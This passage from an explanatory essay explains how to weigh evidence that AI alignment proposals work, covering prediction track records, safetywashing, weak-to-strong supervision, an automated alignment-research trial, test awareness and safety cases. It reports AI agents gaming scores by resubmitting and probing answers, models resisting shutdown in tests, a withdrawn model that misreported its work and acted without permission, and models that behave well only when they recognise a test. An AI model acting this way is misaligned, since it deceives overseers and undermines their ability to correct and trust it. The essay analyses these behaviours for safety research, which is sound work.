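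His doubt affects some projections more than others. An assessor can say that the traffic-light goal favours empty roads without knowing how an AI would empty them. But predicting that a monitor will catch harmful plans, or that a judge will understand a debate, assumes that people can still follow what the AI is doing, which they can't at the third level.

Conitzer also shows how much the outcome depends on the size of the risk. Suppose two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the developer who does it and causes expected damage *r* to each of them. If *r* is 0.25 and both start, each gains 0.5. If *r* is 0.75, each does better by starting whatever the other does, so both start and end up at −0.5 each, whereas each would have had 0 if neither had started. If *r* is 1.5, starting hurts even the developer who does it.

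This assumes that two attempts do twice the damage of one. If self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, a second attempt adds no risk. With *r* still at 1.5, a developer that expects the other to start gets −0.5 by joining in and −1.5 by holding back. Neither would start alone, but each may start because it expects the other to. If most proposals fail for the same reason, the second assumption is more realistic. Under either assumption, the right choice depends on *r*, and projection doesn't yet give a value for it.

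### The record of predictions

Some predictions about capable AI are now old enough to check, including two dated predictions by Yudkowsky. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". In a 1996 essay that Goertzel quotes, Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles every two years of research. Once AIs did the research, the next doublings would take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years. He calculated that this runaway growth, the "singularity", would come in 2021. He has since disowned parts of the essay.

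| Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Systems will exploit faults in the measure that rewards them | Came true, as when coding models cheat on tests |
| Teams with imperfect, messy designs will get ahead of those seeking proofs (Fox and Sotala, 2013) | Came true so far |
| Advanced AI will try to preserve itself (Omohundro, 2007) | Partly true: some models avoided shutdown in tests, but clearer instructions removed most of the resistance |
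| AI will take everyday requests too literally, like Mickey Mouse's broom (Soares, 2017) | Mostly wrong for language models, which usually do what users mean |
| Nanotechnology will destroy humanity by 2010 (Yudkowsky) | Wrong |
| The singularity will come in 2021 (Yudkowsky, 1996) | Wrong |
| A "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents will share goals such as gaining resources (Bostrom, 2014) | Too loose to check, because "broad" could mean 1% or 90% |
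| Alignment will fail in a sharp left turn (Soares, 2022) | Too loose to check, with no date or level of ability |
| A superintelligence built with present methods will kill everyone (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) | Nobody can check it safely |

The two failed dates are a reason to distrust Yudkowsky's confidence about timing, but they don't refute his argument about AI. As Shariatmadari says, someone can be a "serial doom-monger" and still be right. Researchers have also missed dangers. Conitzer isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated several safety failures of the past two years, such as the precise form of recent hacking incidents and the tendency of some reasoning models to reach conclusions that lead them to act against their safety training.

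The predictions that came true mostly described a fault and how it would arise. The predictions that failed most clearly were those with dates, and claims about how suddenly or how badly things will go wrong remain untested. An assessor therefore has better grounds for trusting a projection of where a proposal could break than one of when it will break or how many people will die.

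## What counts as evidence that a proposal is making progress

Once a projection has shown where a proposal could break, its authors may change the design, run tests and report that the fault is gone. Five questions help an assessor decide how much that report is worth:

- Did the fault go away without a new one appearing?
- Did anyone predict the result before the test?
- Is it more than a by-product of general ability?
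- Does it hold or improve as models get larger?
- Does it survive people who are trying to break it?

### Repairs that cause new faults

To tell whether a proposal is making progress, researchers have to test behaviour they weren't trying to change. Consistency training, for example, teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains flattery or a jailbreak (wording meant to get around its safety training). It reduces sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) point out in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that it can also reinforce bad tendencies a model already has. Researchers who tested only for sycophancy would see the improvement but not this side effect.

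Chen and colleagues did better in one of their own experiments. AI agents spent a week on each of two open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, looking for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once, and they reduced all ten. The researchers also rejected any method that made a model refuse more harmless requests or recognise more tests as tests, though a fault that nobody was measuring could still have appeared.

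A new version can also lose improvements made in an earlier one. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. In internal tests, the new model had been less honest about what it had done and had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A fix that works in one version therefore needs to be tested again in the next.

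### Predictions made in advance

Suppose a team tries its method on 20 independent benchmarks, and each has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the team names one benchmark beforehand, the chance of a lucky improvement on that benchmark is 5%.

Gao and colleagues' curve for over-optimisation met this standard. A procedure in Chen and colleagues' study looks similar but achieves less. Each agent had to write a short paper on its method before training, and nobody could edit it afterwards. This stopped agents from inventing a rationale after seeing the score, but the papers didn't include a predicted score.

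As a stronger test, Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster to predict the failures of one generation of models from what people knew about the previous one. The known failures of past generations would serve as the correct answers.

A prediction is most useful when the proposal's critics expect a different result. If the traffic software's developers predict that it will keep journeys short once it can close roads, and a critic predicts that it will push cars into side streets without cameras, one simulation can provide evidence against either prediction.

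### Safety scores and general ability

Larger models tend to do better on most tests, including many that people call safety tests. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues checked how much of the apparent progress in safety this explained. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. These scores mostly rise and fall together, so they combined them into one capability score per model, using the combination that accounts for most of the differences between models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark followed that score.

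Rank correlation is one way to measure this. If *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two measures and *n* is the number of models, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on a safety benchmark. The squared differences add up to 2, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Someone who knew only the capability ranking could almost reproduce the safety ranking. If the safety ranks were 4, 1, 5, 2, 3, ρ would be −0.1, and the capability ranking would be almost no help in predicting them.

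Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with both general capability and the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. Ren's team called this safetywashing and wanted safety researchers to concentrate on goals that could be separated empirically from general capability.

A benchmark can measure something people need, such as truthfulness, and also correlate with capability. If any larger model would have scored higher, a higher score is no reason to credit the proposal. A low correlation with capability isn't enough either, because a benchmark that measured nothing would also have one.

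A newer model can score worse on alignment than the one before it, as GPT-6.1 Astra has since done. Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by comparing a model with itself. Chen and colleagues tested the same model before and after brief extra training and didn't let their agents copy answers from a stronger model. An improvement in that comparison can't come from using a bigger model.

### Weak-to-strong tests

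Researchers can't yet test how people would supervise an AI much more capable than themselves, but they can have a weak model supervise a stronger one. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this kind of experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, and encouraged it to trust its own confident answers when the teacher disagreed. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5, which was much better than its teacher but worse than it could have done if trained on correct answers.

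Performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures how much of that potential the student reaches:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student gets after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher. The measure becomes unreliable when the teacher's score is close to the ceiling. If the ceiling were 62%, an error of one percentage point in the student's score would change the PGR by 0.5.

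In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, for about $18,000, and reached 0.97. One of the agents' simpler methods scored 0.75 by keeping only the half of the training examples where the teacher's answer best fitted the student's own way of grouping similar texts.

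Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports tests of two of the best ideas on other tasks. The top method reached 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding. The second reached 0.75 in mathematics and made coding worse.

A third idea had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. When Wen and colleagues applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it added half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they extracted the larger model's preferences too crudely, and they tried only one idea on it, so the result doesn't establish that such methods fail in large models. But it does show that a high PGR on small models isn't enough evidence of progress.

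The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. Agents worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time, resubmitting and checking how the score changed. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so they could still tune legitimate methods to the test, and the 0.97 result may be somewhat too high.

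These experiments also leave out two difficulties of supervising superhuman AI. The experimenters had the correct answers, which they needed to calculate the ceiling. And a small model's mistakes may be easier for a student to ignore than human mistakes, which often follow consistent biases that a capable student could learn to copy.

### The August 2026 trial

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave AI agents a broader task, which was to find training methods that would reduce these ten failures in models of about two to seven billion parameters:

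| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by an attack |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
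| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a method, train the model for about half an hour and send it to a separate program for scoring. The agents knew the names of the three to five benchmarks that determined their score but never saw the questions. Another benchmark was completely hidden from them.

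For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the distance to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. For example, if a method closes 0.5, 0.5 and 0.05 of the distance on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.35 but the geometric mean is about 0.23. If a method left even one benchmark unimproved, its overall score was zero.

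The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's score on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. They counted a reduction as clear only if the 95% confidence interval for the new score lay entirely below the interval for the old one, so a small but real loss could pass.

The agents made progress on all ten failures, and the leading method for each also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers ran one of the top methods for each failure on a larger model, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size, and the gains persisted. This is better evidence about the effect of size than a high PGR on one small student, although two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result didn't carry over to other tests.

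The last check was Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. At both model sizes, the treated models did better than the originals on almost every type of failure. Nobody had used Petri scores to choose the methods in this part of the trial, so the audit was an independent test.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and in all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Starting them with a human idea did not affect how well they did.

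The comparison favours the agents because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas per failure. If every method really closed 20% of the distance and random error had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best of 150 would appear to close about 33%, and the best of four about 25%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and conclude that agents can supply more promising methods than people can, at about $4 an hour compared with $150, and that people can then refine them.

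Monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance, and none became a reported result.

### What the trial shows about stronger successors

One smaller experiment used a weaker AI to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version had a Petri alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had used only about 2,400 training examples.

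This is a small version of one link in the chain that Clymer and Leike describe, and it went well. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI. And people had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them.

Chen and colleagues list further limits. They don't know whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers make models more capable. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, so agents would have no score to improve. Others may appear only after days of work, so each experiment would take much longer and alignment could fall behind capability. The agents in the trial weren't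 trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

The trial is therefore good evidence that AI can repair faults people already know how to measure. It supports claims at Pu and colleagues' level of single updates, but provides little evidence about a line of successors. The title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits "well-characterized", although the result depends on the failures being well characterized.

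### Attacks, and models that recognise tests

A repair that blocks known attacks may fail against new ones. The jailbreak benchmarks in the August trial used three kinds of attack: a string of text added to the request, a role-playing persona and a rewording. An attacker who knows how the repair works can look for a fourth kind. The Petri audits come closer to a real attack because the auditor creates its own scenarios, but the auditor doesn't study a particular repair to find its weak points.

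*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that seemed to pass its pre-deployment tests. When OpenAI gave staff limited access, the model failed in ways those tests had not revealed. It failed without anyone attacking it, because the tests didn't resemble long tasks closely enough. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests, and it says that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in real use. That is the result to look for, though this is the company's own account.

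Even a realistic test loses value if the model can tell it is a test. Suppose a model misbehaves on 10% of real tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in 1% of them. If its successor recognises 99%, that figure falls to 0.1%. The test results look ten times better, although behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored 92%. Later models may well do better. The experiment shows that a model can recognise tests when asked, but it doesn't show that the model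 behaves differently when it recognises one.

Developers now treat a model's recognition that it is being tested as something to measure in its own right. Chen and colleagues rejected repairs to their larger models that increased this recognition. OpenAI's training guidelines recommend that developers track it and set thresholds that block a run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Training a model to stop mentioning that it has noticed a test would defeat the purpose, since the model might still notice.

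### Safety cases for systems that don't exist yet

All this evidence comes from existing systems, but developers have to decide whether to train the next one. A safety case is meant to connect the evidence to that decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used them.

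Suppose the city wants to train traffic software that can set tolls. Its safety case might run as follows:

1. A smaller version behaved well in simulated cities, including ones where a bad goal would have paid off.
2. The tests would have caught it if it had a bad goal, because they caught versions to which engineers had deliberately given one.
3. The planned version will be similar enough for these results to apply to it.
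4. If that is wrong, the software can't change real tolls during training, and monitors will stop the run.

The third step is to infer from the small version how the planned system, which nobody has built, will behave. Suppose the city thinks there is a 90% chance that the test results will carry over to the planned system. It puts the chance of a bad goal at 5% if they do and 50% if they don't. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%, or 9.5%. Better tests of the small version might cut the 5% to 1%, but the total would still be 5.9%, because 5 percentage points come from the possibility that the results don't carry over. To reduce those 5 points, the city has to test versions closer in size to the planned one, or scale up in smaller steps.

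In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones to study how the models behaved and check its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The documentation would cover how training avoids rewarding bad behaviour and how the developers contain and monitor the model. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review that follows. Another member of staff looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

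The dissenting report requires someone to play the breaker in Christiano's game, but everyone in this process works for the company that wants to train the model. The guidelines also don't cover deployment. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

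Outsiders are starting to test parts of the argument. The evaluation group Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the claims they will examine: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests and attacks don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. The second and third claims depend on the fourth, because finding no subversion means little if nobody could have detected it. If the fourth is wrong, the other two fail with it. Bowkis and colleagues warn that evidence with shared assumptions can fail together in this way.

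Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information but not a finding just because it is unfavourable.

### Findings that should change confidence

An assessor can compare a proposal's results with this list. A finding in the right-hand column doesn't prove that the proposal will fail, but its proponents should have to explain it before anyone builds a more capable version.

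| Raises confidence | Lowers confidence |
|---|---|
| The fault shrinks, and broad tests find no new one | Another fault grows, or the model refuses more harmless requests |
| The authors predicted a result that their critics expected not to happen | The authors chose which benchmark to report after seeing the scores |
| The treated model beats an otherwise identical untreated one | The only comparison is with an older, less capable model |
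| The effect holds or grows across several model sizes | The effect disappears into the noise in a production model |
| Hidden tests and independent audits agree with the visible scores | Visible scores rise while hidden ones stay flat |
| People who know how the repair works fail to break it | Only a fixed list of old attacks has failed |
| The repair survives further training on other tasks | Nobody has trained the model further and tested it again |
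| Behaviour in real use matches the tests | Real use reveals failures the tests missed, or the model gets better at recognising tests |
| The safety case names the changes that would make its evidence out of date | The safety case assumes that the next system will resemble the last |
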